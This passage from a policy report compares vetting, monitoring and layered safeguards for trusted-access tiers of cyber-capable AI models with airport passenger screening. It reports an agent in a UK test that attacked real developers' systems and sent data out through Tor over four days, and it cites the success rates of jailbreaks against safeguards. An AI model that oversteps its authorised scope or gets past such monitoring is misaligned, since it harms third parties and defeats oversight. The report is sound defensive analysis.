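The difference is even larger in the earlier example. If the company has time for only 100 reviews before the attack, it finds the attacker 50 percent of the time by reviewing the 100 risky accounts, about 5 percent of the time by using the square-root rule, and 1 percent of the time by drawing accounts uniformly at random.

Meng also showed that if reviewers have no records but get many rounds of searches, the policy that minimizes the attacker's chance of escaping approaches picking people with equal probability. Press used airport checkpoints as an example of repeated draws, but approved AI accounts are a better one. Reviewers get many chances to catch an attacker who needs a model's help for weeks, but may get only one if the attacker wants a single exploit. A company could prepare for both kinds of attacker by reviewing every new Red Team account in its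 first days and spreading later reviews more evenly.

### When attackers respond to the reviews

All of these rules depend on the risk estimates staying valid after the company starts using them. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued for random searches because attackers can learn the profile and avoid matching it. Economists have also modelled how searches affect the number of people who attempt a crime.

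Persico and Todd (2005), in *Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security*, model the screening of two groups of passengers. Passengers commit a crime if they gain more from it than they expect to lose, which depends on how often screeners search their group and how often a search succeeds. Screeners try to catch as many criminals as possible, so they focus on the group where searches are more productive. As they search that group more, fewer of its members offend, until searching the other group is equally productive.

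In this model, better detection always reduces crime, but better targeting may increase crime overall even as it reduces it in the targeted group. Suppose a company divides its reviews equally between 1,000 risky accounts, which include ten attackers, and 1,000 safer ones, which include two, then moves all its reviews to the risky accounts. This deters one attacker there, but three more users in the safer group decide they can get away with an attack. Each review is now more likely to find an attacker, but the total number of attackers has risen from 12 to 14.

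Persico and Todd thought this was unlikely at airports. They cited customs data in which directed searches were about six times as likely as random ones to find contraband, and doubted that searching low-risk people more would deter enough of them to make up for the deterrence lost by searching others less. They also considered criminals who hire someone from the less-searched group, much as an attacker might buy access to an account with a good record.

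Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, found that the effect of profiling depends on how the airport uses it. If staff search everyone the profile flags and scan everyone else, profiling helps only if the profile is good enough relative to the scanner. With a very good scanner, profiling can increase costs, catch fewer attackers, make the scanner's alarms less reliable and inconvenience more innocent passengers. If the airport instead sends flagged and unflagged passengers through separate scanners, each adjusted to that group's risk, profiling improves overall welfare even when the scanners are very good.

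*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (Cavusoglu, Kwark and colleagues, 2013) presents a later model in which attackers can manipulate their profiles. Its results are more favourable to profiling than those of the other two models. With the best settings, either way of using the profile does at least as well as no profiling on cost, detection and searches of innocent passengers.

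The models therefore differ on whether profiling can backfire, probably partly because the searchers in them have different goals. Persico and Todd's screeners maximise the number of criminals they catch, which is not the same as minimising crime. The 2013 result holds for an airport that chooses the best settings, and such an airport can choose to give little weight to a profile that attackers have learned to beat. A company that rewarded reviewers for each attacker they found would be closer to Persico and Todd's model, and could neglect the accounts that look safe.

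The 2010 result suggests adjusting the automatic monitor for each tier instead of sending every high-risk user to a human reviewer. A request for a working exploit is routine from a Red Team account, but the monitor should flag it if it comes from a team that applied for access only to analyse malware.

Some reviews should also be unpredictable. In *Randomness at Airport Security*, Schneier (2007) welcomed software that Los Angeles International Airport had begun using to place police checkpoints at random, so that plotters watching the airport could not learn a pattern. Jackson and colleagues suggested randomly varying the search that trusted travellers still get, which might allow a lighter search on average. An AI company could tell approved users that it reviews every account at least once a year, but not when.

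### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

Reviewers can examine past activity only if the company has stored it. Anthropic normally requires retention but exempts some organisations. The exemption covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A company that builds a security product on Defense Access for its customers must leave retention on.

The requirement also affects where customers can use the programme. On Google's Agent Platform, they have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automatic safety flags, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that it has exempted from its usual monitoring.

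OpenAI generally requires an arrangement called Private Safety Processing for approved organisations' API projects that store no data. By default, programs can connect to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, which would stop a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere.

Both companies tell customers to keep security work apart from their other use of the models. Anthropic does not allow the programme in a developer account's default workspace, and it advises organisations to give each tier its own workspace, role or cloud account. OpenAI says the workspace used for security work should not also run products for customers. Separation limits the number of people with dangerous access and makes monitoring easier, because a marketing question in a penetration-testing workspace suggests the wrong people are using it. It does not help much against an attacker inside the testing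 team, whose requests look like the rest of the team's.

To detect such an attacker, reviewers need to compare the targets with the authorised work. A testing firm could register the network addresses and dates of each job before starting, and the monitor could flag activity outside them. Attackers could register false jobs, but that would put a false statement about a named target on record, and the AI company could contact the target's owner.

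### Reviewing an agent's actions

Stored data can help a company find a malicious user, but perhaps too late to stop an agent that is already attacking someone. In the July test, the unsanctioned activity took place over four days. AISI discovered it on the last day, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI was not monitoring the test in real time, and acknowledged that doing so might have caught or stopped the agent earlier.

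AISI had deliberately switched off the classifiers and allowed internet access, and it warned against assuming that agents would behave this way elsewhere. Still, the test was closer to an approved user's situation than to the public's. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the organisations invited to use Mythos 5 also got it without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5.

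OpenAI's automatic reviewer for agents is meant to act earlier, because it can block a destructive action before it happens. OpenAI also advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to sensitive systems or the open internet. A sandbox with no internet access would have prevented the attack on the open-source project. Penetration testers often have to reach a client's network through the internet, but they could allow connections only to the addresses in the contract.

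Organisations can change the automatic reviewer's policy to suit their work. A security testing firm may need to do this because an authorised test can look destructive. But a malicious user could also loosen the policy, so the reviewer mainly protects honest users from their own agents. OpenAI therefore still needs monitoring that the customer does not control.

### Narrowing or withdrawing access

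Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The earlier arithmetic on wrong refusals also applies to withdrawing access. Attackers are rare among approved users, so most suspicious activity will have an innocent explanation. Wrongly withdrawing access may also do more harm than wrongly refusing it, because the user has built the model into their work and could lose it while responding to an attack.

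Narrowing a user's access is a useful compromise when the evidence of misuse is weak. If a Red Team user scans an unexpected network, the company could move them to Defense Access until their firm produces the client's permission. The firm could still analyse malware in the meantime, and an attacker would lose the most dangerous abilities. If the model has already helped to steal data from someone who never agreed to a test, the company should suspend the account before investigating. It should then give the user a reviewer to contact and a deadline for the decision, since someone else might have stolen the account.

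### Clients' secrets

Monitoring greatly reduces privacy for security firms. Their requests may contain a client's source code, a map of its network, working passwords and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which the firm has usually promised to keep confidential. If the AI company stores the requests, more people can read them, and a thief who broke into the store would find instructions for attacking many organisations. The reported access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor shows that a thief might not have to get past the company's main defences.

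Anthropic's exemption covers only internal use, so it does not help firms that test other people's systems. These firms probably have the strictest duties of confidentiality, but they could also most easily disguise an attack as ordinary work, since they routinely break into systems they do not own. Exempting them would remove records in the cases where reviewers most need them.

Anthropic's planned system for storing data in the customer's cloud would reduce the amount of sensitive material Anthropic holds. But if the customer can delete or alter the data, an attacker inside the customer's firm could remove the evidence. Anthropic could guard against this by keeping a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would reveal any later change without revealing the contents.

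Keeping data for less time would also reduce the privacy risk, but the data must last until someone can review it. A team that reviews 200 accounts a day needs 50 days to review 10,000. If the company deletes everything after 30 days, the record of a single misuse could be gone before anyone looks. The company could instead keep flagged sessions for longer, delete the rest sooner and review the riskiest accounts first. Security firms can help by replacing clients' names and passwords with placeholders before sending a request, although they cannot disguise a target's address if the model has to connect to it.

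## Combining layers and testing whether they work

Monitoring is one of several layers around a model, along with the application check, the login and the model's safeguards. Every layer misses some attackers, so a company depends on the others to catch them. The number of attackers who get past every layer depends largely on whether the layers miss the same people.

### How much several layers stop

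Suppose three layers each stop 70 percent of attackers. If they are independent, so that an attacker who passes one is no more likely than any other to pass the next, the share who get through all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

Now suppose a fifth of attackers have something that defeats all three layers, such as a stolen approved account, while the rest face the same odds as before. The share who get through is

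20% + 80% × 2.7% = about 22%

Independence between layers matters more than the number of layers. Two more layers of the same strength would barely help if stolen accounts defeated them too, because leakage would still be just over 20 percent. One extra layer that stopped 70 percent of all attackers, including those with stolen accounts, would cut leakage to under 7 percent. A phone call to the account's owner about an unusual job might be such a layer.

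Testing the layers one at a time does not reveal the problem. In this example, each layer stops 70 percent of the four-fifths of attackers it can affect, or 56 percent of all attackers. A tester who multiplied together the share of attackers that each layer misses would predict that 8.5 percent get through all the layers, but the true figure is 22 percent.

The Congressional Research Service describes layered security as calling for elements "relatively independent and isolated from one another". Layers can interfere with each other. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) gives the example of officers who look for nervous passengers at a checkpoint. If the checkpoint makes everyone agitated, a nervous attacker is harder to spot.

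### Officers who watch for suspicious behaviour

The TSA added a layer to the checkpoint with its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme. Officers watched the queue in pairs and gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who scored enough points got a search and an informal interview, which took 13 minutes on average. If their behaviour then seemed more suspicious, the officers called the police. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

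When GAO reviewed SPOT in 2013, it found little scientific support for the idea. It examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54 percent of the time, little better than guessing. One of the reviews found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without it.

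GAO also counted what happened to the passengers whom officers picked out at 49 airports over two years:

| Outcome | Passengers |
|---|---|
| Officers referred them for a search and interview | about 61,000 |
| Officers then called the police | about 8,700 |
| Police arrested them | 365 |

The programme's records listed reasons for arrest such as false documents, outstanding warrants, drugs and undeclared cash, but not terrorism. The TSA said that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to look for terrorist links, but that it rarely learned the outcome.

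An arrest rate of 0.6 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many arrests would follow from searching people at random. DHS had made that comparison in a 2011 study. Officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers they had selected with SPOT and 71,589 they were supposed to select at random. They found substantially more people with false documents, illegal items or other grounds for arrest among the passengers selected with SPOT.

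The design was sensible, but the airports did not follow it closely. Officers knew which passengers were in the random group, so they may have searched the others harder. Some airports left out types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search, which probably removed low-risk people from the random group. At one airport, officers chose passengers by calling out a number that came to mind, such as seven, and taking the seventh passenger. Eighteen airports also joined more than seven months late, when the mix of travellers may have been different.

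Even a well-run study of this kind would have measured success by how well screeners caught smugglers and people with outstanding warrants, who have reasons to be nervous at an airport but may not behave like terrorists. GAO cited a 2008 study for the Department of Defense that made the same criticism.

DHS rejected GAO's advice to limit funding, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the behavioural signs. The TSA later revised its list of signs, but in 2017 GAO found that 28 of the 36 on the new list still lacked valid evidence.

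AI companies should therefore expect little from a reviewer's impression that an applicant is honest. GAO found more promising results for interviews with unexpected questions. On a video call with the head of a penetration-testing team, a reviewer would probably learn more by asking how the team solved a problem on a past job than by watching for signs of nervousness.

### Surveillance of flagged passengers

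Quiet Skies was a TSA programme that flagged certain passengers for extra scrutiny and sent air marshals to watch them. According to The Points Guy, the marshals' checklist included whether a passenger stared, touched their face or went to the bathroom. The site also reports that only one passenger was refused travel as a result of the programme in the financial years 2015 to 2019.

The DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, found that the TSA had set no performance goals or measures that could show whether Quiet Skies worked. The TSA also did not always follow its own guidance for the programme, and no central office made sure staff handled passengers' data properly.

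Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, closed Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. She said it cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist and had become a political weapon (The Washington Times, 2025). The House Oversight Committee (2025) agreed that the program had been misused politically. The senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee called that accusation a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).

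The lack of captured terrorists is weak evidence that Quiet Skies did not work. If none of the flagged passengers was planning an attack, even a perfect surveillance programme would have caught nobody. The auditor's criticism that the TSA had no measure of success is more serious, because without one the TSA could not show that the programme was worth its cost. A company that monitors approved AI users could end up in the same position, because it may find few or no attackers in most years.

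### Layers that worked separately on paper

In November 2012 the TSA began sending some unvetted passengers through PreCheck lanes, under a process called managed inclusion. The lanes were sometimes underused, and the TSA wanted a quarter of all passengers to get lighter screening by the end of 2013. Passengers in these lanes went through a metal detector, whereas the standard lanes had body scanners. To make up for the lighter search, the TSA relied on five layers, which GAO described in 2014:

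| Layer | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Watch-list check | Kept known high-risk passengers out of the lane |
| Random selection | A device, typically an iPad, chose who could use the lane |
| Behaviour detection | Officers watched the queue and could send people back to a standard lane |
| Explosives detection | A dog sniffed passengers, or staff swabbed some passengers' hands |
| Random extra searches | The metal detector picked some passengers for another check |

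The TSA tested the layers individually, judged each one effective, and concluded from these tests that managed inclusion was more secure than its normal screening. But it had not tested the whole process. One of its offices recommended such a test in January 2013. In June 2016, the TSA was still developing plans for it, according to GAO (2016).

The layers were also weaker in practice than planned. GAO found that between January and April 2014, airports did not always meet the TSA's requirements for swabbing hands. Roth (2015), the DHS inspector general, told Congress in *TSA* that the additional layers were often "simply not present". A layer's contribution depends on the share of people who go through it as well as its accuracy. If a dog detects 90 percent of explosives but only half of passengers walk past a dog, the layer stops 45 percent of bombers.

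By the time of Roth's testimony, the TSA had stopped using one form of managed inclusion, and it later limited the process to airports with dogs. But for about three years, it had replaced a search of every passenger with a combination of checks whose joint effect nobody had measured. The target for passenger numbers may have contributed to this. A company that sets a target for approved users should make sure it does not meet the target by loosening the check.

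### Covert tests of the checkpoint

A covert test shows how several layers work together, because the tester tries to get a weapon or mock explosive past all of them. In June 2015, ABC News reported that TSA screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests by DHS investigators (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who patted them down missed a fake bomb taped to their back. Government officials confirmed the result to CNN (WTVR (2015), *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*).

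Three successes in 70 tests is a detection rate of 4 percent. The sample is small, but if the tests were representative, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 12 percent.

It is less certain whether the tests were representative. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that undercover testers were like "super terrorists", because they knew the TSA's procedures and could design their tests to beat them. According to Roth's testimony, this objection does not apply to the tests his office finished in September 2015. Ordinary auditors without special knowledge or training carried them out at eight airports of different sizes, and got consistent results at every one. These are probably the tests in the news reports, although the reports mentioned dozens of airports.

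Roth attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error, and argued that the checkpoint had to work as a single system. Good equipment doesn't help if the screener ignores the alarm. His office's tests of checked baggage suggest the same thing. In 2014 the office found no improvement since its 2009 tests, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million in between.

Later tests also went badly. Fortune (2017) cited a source who put the failure rate in new tests at around 80 percent, which may be an improvement, though the tests may have been different. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that its four covert tests since 2014 had consistently found problems and that the TSA's own tests had produced similar results.

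Finding a weakness helps only if the people who can fix it learn about it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes an audit of airport checkpoints issued by the inspector general in November 2025. DHS classified a key finding so strictly that only 13 people could see it, none of them TSA leaders. By March 2026 the inspector general had received no formal response, although the legal deadline is 90 days. An AI company should decide before a test who will receive the results and who has to act on them.

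### Ways around the checkpoint

The covert tests concern passengers, but airport workers with badges can reach aircraft and checked bags by other routes. In 2015, Roth's office had the records of more than 900,000 of these workers checked against a US intelligence database on terrorism. It found 73 with active badges and terrorism-related codes. A code does not prove that someone is a terrorist, but it is a reason to look at them, and the TSA had missed these workers because government policy kept it from receiving all the codes.

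A more recent audit instead found that the TSA had failed to enforce its rules at about 20 airports, according to *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026). Some workers kept active badges for months after the TSA had received disqualifying information about them.

With badges, as with the stolen account in the earlier arithmetic, one mistake can defeat several layers at once. AI companies could test for such mistakes by asking a cooperating customer to report that an employee has left, then measuring how long the employee keeps access.

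### Why the lack of attacks proves little

No attack like that of September 2001 has succeeded in the United States since, but this does not show that airport checkpoints work. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who gives most of the credit to stronger cockpit doors and to passengers who now know they must fight back. If he is right, the record would be much the same even if the checkpoints worked poorly.

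The record would also look the same if few terrorists had tried, since even a system that stops nothing has a perfect record when nobody attacks. If terrorists had tried three times, a system that stops only 37 percent of attacks would still have a one in twenty chance of stopping all three.

The system may also have prevented attacks by deterring people who expected to be caught. But in 2017, GAO found that the TSA had no data on deterrence for any of its security measures, including air marshals, whose main purpose is deterrence and who cost about $800 million a year. Similarly, Israel had avoided major attacks on its airlines and airports for over 40 years as of 2014, but the Congressional Research Service said that nobody had determined how much its strict screening contributed.

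A clean record is even weaker evidence that screening works at an AI company than it is in aviation. The bombing of an airliner becomes public knowledge, but a company may never learn that its model helped someone break into a computer system.

### Estimates for the whole aviation system

There are too few attacks to measure the layers' combined effect, so researchers have to estimate it. In their study of PreCheck, for example, Stewart and Mueller estimated that a bomb plot had about a 7 percent chance of succeeding overall and that the checkpoint had a 25 to 30 percent chance of stopping the bomber. These figures imply that all the other obstacles together would let about 10 percent of plots through.

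These figures make the covert test results less alarming. If the checkpoint stopped only 4 percent of bombers, an attack's chance of success would rise to about 9.5 percent. The testers did not have to recruit anyone, buy explosives or build a working bomb, so the police had no chance to catch them before they reached the airport. The tests therefore covered only part of aviation security, although Roth said they accurately reflected the effectiveness of the whole system.

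The 7 percent figure relies on judgement and is consistent with multiplying the probabilities for each layer as if they were independent. Independence is doubtful, because a group careful enough to avoid the police is probably also more likely to build a bomb that works. The true chance of success could be much higher than 7 percent for a careful group and much lower for a careless one.

The covert tests also matter for the RAND model, whose central case assumed that an ordinary search catches 80 percent of attackers. If it catches only 4 percent, about 95 of 100 attackers get through with a trusted lane and 96 without one, even if every attacker applies for trusted status. A company should therefore test its ordinary safeguards before estimating how much a trusted tier would weaken security.

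The TSA's own estimates had similar weaknesses. In a 2012 analysis, the TSA concluded that behaviour-detection officers were an integral part of the checkpoint. GAO found that the TSA took its evidence of their effectiveness from the flawed 2011 study. The TSA also assumed that one officer could meaningfully assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds, but it had no data on the actual number. In 2014 the TSA built a tool to compare combinations of measures at the checkpoint and in baggage screening. Three years later, GAO found that the agency still had no way to compare costs and effectiveness across the entire system.

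### The layers around an AI model

AI companies use five main layers of defense against misuse. The table shows what can defeat each layer and how approval for Daybreak Blue changed that layer when OpenAI introduced the tier in August 2026.

| Layer | What can defeat it | Effect of Blue approval |
|---|---|---|
| Application check | A convincing false applicant or a stolen approved account | Added |
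| Account security | An insider, or a user who shares access | Strengthened |
| Classifiers outside the model | A request that looks harmless | Removed |
| Trained refusals | A request that looks harmless | Kept |
| Monitoring | Misuse that resembles the user's normal work | Kept |

A trusted tier thus removes some layers while adding others, as managed inclusion did at airports. OpenAI adds a check on the person but removes one on the request. The two checks are valuable together because they use different evidence. Roth defended the airport checkpoint on similar grounds. He pointed out that intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001, and concluded that every passenger needed some screening, regardless of database results.

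Someone who steals a Daybreak Red account gets past even more of the layers. The thief doesn't have to apply for access, uses a model that refuses few requests, and can do offensive work without looking out of place. Monitoring is the only layer left, because the thief has already defeated account security.

The trusted tier is also a separate route that attackers can try without giving up the public one. An attacker who fails the application check can still send requests to the public model. OpenAI's August test allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose every attacker applies, those who fail use the public model, and everyone sends the same number of advanced requests. The share of attackers' requests that succeed would be:

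| Attackers the application check approves | With a Blue tier | With a Red tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 48.3% |

For Blue, even a poor application check makes little difference, because the trained refusals still stop almost everything in the test. For Red, the application check determines most of the result. These figures don't account for monitoring or repeated attempts at a refused request.

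### Tests of cyber safeguards

Companies and governments have tested some of this system's layers, and their results from 2026 vary greatly. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known technique over 99 percent of the time, while simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time.

OpenAI's August test is one of the few that measure how two layers work together. Refusals alone let through 2.0 percent of requests, and adding the guardrails reduced this to 1.5 percent, so the guardrails stopped only a quarter of what the refusals had missed. Guardrails that stopped 90 percent of harmful requests, independently of the refusals, would have reduced it to 0.2 percent.

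Either the guardrails are weak against these requests, or they mostly catch the ones that the model would refuse anyway. OpenAI could find out which by applying the guardrails to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which rarely refuses. If they blocked most of its answers, the guardrails would be strong but overlap with the public model's refusals. They might still be a useful backup if someone found a way around those refusals. OpenAI did not report such a test. It also did not say how many requests it used, so the half-point difference could also be partly due to chance.

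Results for known techniques and fixed lists of requests are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt. Anthropic's figure of over 99 percent shows that it closed the gap Amazon's researchers had reported, but not how long the next group would need to find another. It would be useful to measure how many hours skilled testers take to get a prohibited result, because this indicates the effort an attacker would need.

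Anthropic's monitoring detected the espionage campaign of September 2025, but only after the attackers had broken into some organisations. A test of monitoring should therefore record how long detection takes as well as whether it happens.

OpenAI also advises its Daybreak customers to test their sandbox boundaries regularly. Otherwise a customer may not notice a gap until an agent goes through it.

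### Testing the application check with planted applicants

None of these results measures how often a company approves an attacker. A company could estimate this by having testers pose as attackers and apply for access, much as researchers posed as customers to test company-formation firms. The share of these applications that it approves would be an estimate of the check's miss rate.

A perfect result does not mean that the miss rate is zero. If the check misses a share m of attackers, the chance that it refuses n planted applicants in a row is

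(1 − m)ⁿ

With 60 applicants and a miss rate of 5 percent, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. A check that bad would rarely produce a perfect result, but one slightly better could do so more than 5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 60 refusals in a row therefore rule out only miss rates above about 5 percent. A convenient approximation is that the limit is three divided by the number of trials:

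| Planted applicants, all refused | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One mistake in 60 trials would raise the limit to about 8 percent, and three would raise it to about 12 percent.

The number of trials should depend on what the company needs to know. Ten would be cheap and might be enough to expose a badly broken check. Daybreak Red requires much more evidence. By the earlier calculation, even blocking every advanced request from the public would offset the Red tier's added risk only if the check approved fewer than 1.6 percent of attackers. To show that the approval rate is that low, OpenAI would need to test 186 planted applicants and have the check reject all of them.

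That would be a lot of work for the reviewers of a small tier. A company could spread the trials over a year and combine the results, but it would have to start counting again after any major change to the check.

The statistics also assume that the trials are independent. If 60 applicants all present the same kind of false evidence to the same software, they will probably all get the same answer, and the company will learn little more than it would from one. The planted applicants should differ in the ways that real attackers do. Some could have no professional record, some could represent a business that does no security work, and some could have genuine qualifications but a suspicious purpose. If the company divided 60 applicants equally among four types, catching all 15 of one type would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 18 percent for that type.

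Applicants with genuine qualifications are the most important group to include in the test, but their results are the hardest to interpret. Even an excellent reviewer would approve such a person if the application contained no sign of bad intent. The company can use the miss rate for this group to judge how much it has to rely on monitoring, but a high rate would not mean that reviewers were careless.

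The reviewers should not know which applications are tests, or they may examine them more carefully, as SPOT officers may have done with the passengers they had chosen. Staff outside the review team should run the test and keep the list of planted applicants. They would also need permission from any firm that verifies identities for the company, and should not use a real person's identity without that person's consent. If the reviewers approve a planted applicant, the company can end the test without giving the tester access to the model.

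A company should test for wrong refusals in the same way, with real security professionals who agree to apply. If it refused 6 of 60, its rate of wrong refusals would probably be between 4 and 20 percent. Without this second test, reviewers could get a perfect score on the first one by refusing everybody.

### Testing the layers together

Testing the application check and the monitoring separately can still give a misleading estimate of how well they work together. Suppose the check approves 20 of 60 planted attackers, and monitoring has caught 60 percent of attackers in its own tests. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of 8 attackers getting through both. But the 20 who passed the check are probably the most convincing, and may also be better at making misuse look like authorised work. If monitoring catches only 5 of them, 15 get through, almost twice the estimate.

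To find out, a company could let some approved testers continue and try to obtain a prohibited result against systems the company owns, without telling its monitoring staff. The company would record which layer stopped each tester and how long that took. Another group should start with access to an approved account, since someone who stole an account would not need to apply. The Red tier is a sensible place to begin because the layers inside the model provide the least protection there.

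Even full tests of this kind would be imperfect, because testers may be less patient than a state-backed group or more skilled than a typical criminal, and they may not think of a method that a real attacker would use. GAO noted in 2019 that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015. Using outside testers as well as the company's staff would reduce the risk that everyone overlooks the same weakness.

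### Which figures companies publish

The companies publish more about their models than about their screening. OpenAI has released several capability tests and the share of advanced requests its models complete at each tier, and has promised a fuller report on GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic has said how often Fable 5's safeguards intervene and how well its new classifier stops one technique. It also publishes the user limits for its tiers and its target times for decisions. Google has given the number of partners in its programme.

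None of the three seems to have published how many people apply, what share it approves or how many legitimate applicants it refuses. They also don't seem to have published the results of planted applications, the number of approved users they have removed for misuse, or the share of test attacks that their monitoring detects. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how likely an attacker is to be approved, though they can judge how much an approved attacker would gain.

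The TSA keeps the results of its covert tests secret, and Roth agreed that it should. Details of how testers got through would help attackers, and a high miss rate might encourage more of them to apply. But once a company has fixed the weaknesses its planted applicants found, it could publish how many there were and how many it approved, without describing their methods. It could give the details to an outside auditor, who would check that the test was realistic and the published numbers were correct.

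## Dividing the work between companies and governments

AI companies carry out nearly all of these checks themselves. American airlines did similar screening until the TSA's Secure Flight program began in 2009, each checking its own passengers against government-supplied watch lists. In 2004, Congress had directed the TSA to take over this work, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why the government took over watch-list matching

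The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that government officials left some terrorists and suspects off the lists they gave airlines because they were reluctant to share the information with private firms and foreign countries. A government agency could check passengers against fuller lists without showing the lists to anyone else.

Airlines also matched names in different ways, so someone whose name resembled one on the list might board freely with one airline and face questions at another. A traveller who cleared up the mistake with one airline might have to start again with the next. Secure Flight applies the same rules to every booking, and travellers who have been through the government's redress scheme can use their case number with any airline.

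The TSA took over only the matching. Airlines still collect passengers' details and, once the TSA responds, issue the boarding passes.

The argument that governments have better intelligence also applies to AI access, though less strongly. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant's employer is a front for a foreign government, which an AI company would be unlikely to learn from a business register. But many hackers have never been identified, and AI companies sometimes know more than governments. Anthropic, for example, used evidence from its own service to identify two students in Hunan as members of an espionage group.

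Consistency is a better reason for a government list, because each AI company sets its own criteria. But a list could make the companies consistent only about whom to bar. They would still have to judge whether an applicant is a real penetration tester, which takes more than checking a name against a list.

Redress becomes more important as decisions become more centralised. If OpenAI wrongly refuses a professional, that person can still apply to Anthropic, but a mistake on a shared list could shut them out of both.

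### Who decides now

OpenAI reviews Daybreak applications itself. Anthropic decides on applications for its two lower tiers, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". In its instructions, Anthropic does not name the agency involved or explain whether the government can veto an applicant. Applicants for Specialized Access must list the tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic sets no target time for a decision on these applications.

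Government help makes sense for this tier because there are few applicants, they want to test systems such as power grids, and officials may be able to confirm that the applicants are authorized to do so. But a European grid operator would apparently need a foreign government's involvement to test its own network this way.

The US government had a much larger say in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could then restore the model to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. At about the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions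 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the controls.

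The department's legal power to do this is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to let the department regulate remote access was still before Congress at the end of June, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued.

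In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the process, complaining that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) ten days before the export controls. Its section on advanced models mostly covers testing. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model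 for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

Under one clause of the order, developers can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get a covered model early. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no rules about who may use the model later. It also states that nothing in the section containing the clause authorises a licence requirement for releasing a model. The order therefore provides no government check or right of appeal for a firm that applies for Red Team Access or an individual who applies for Daybreak Blue.

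A separate clause directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This could help some of the defenders whom the strictest programmes leave out.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold classified but not the framework, which should identify the trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). As of 10 September, the White House had nevertheless chosen not to publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

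People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the government's review and require secure storage and detailed logs of who used the model. It remained unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could.

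It is also unclear how firmly the companies have committed themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. The scheme is voluntary, and Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it could leave gaps if companies decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

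### Customer checks in cloud computing

The US government has come closer to requiring customer checks for cloud computing than for AI models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

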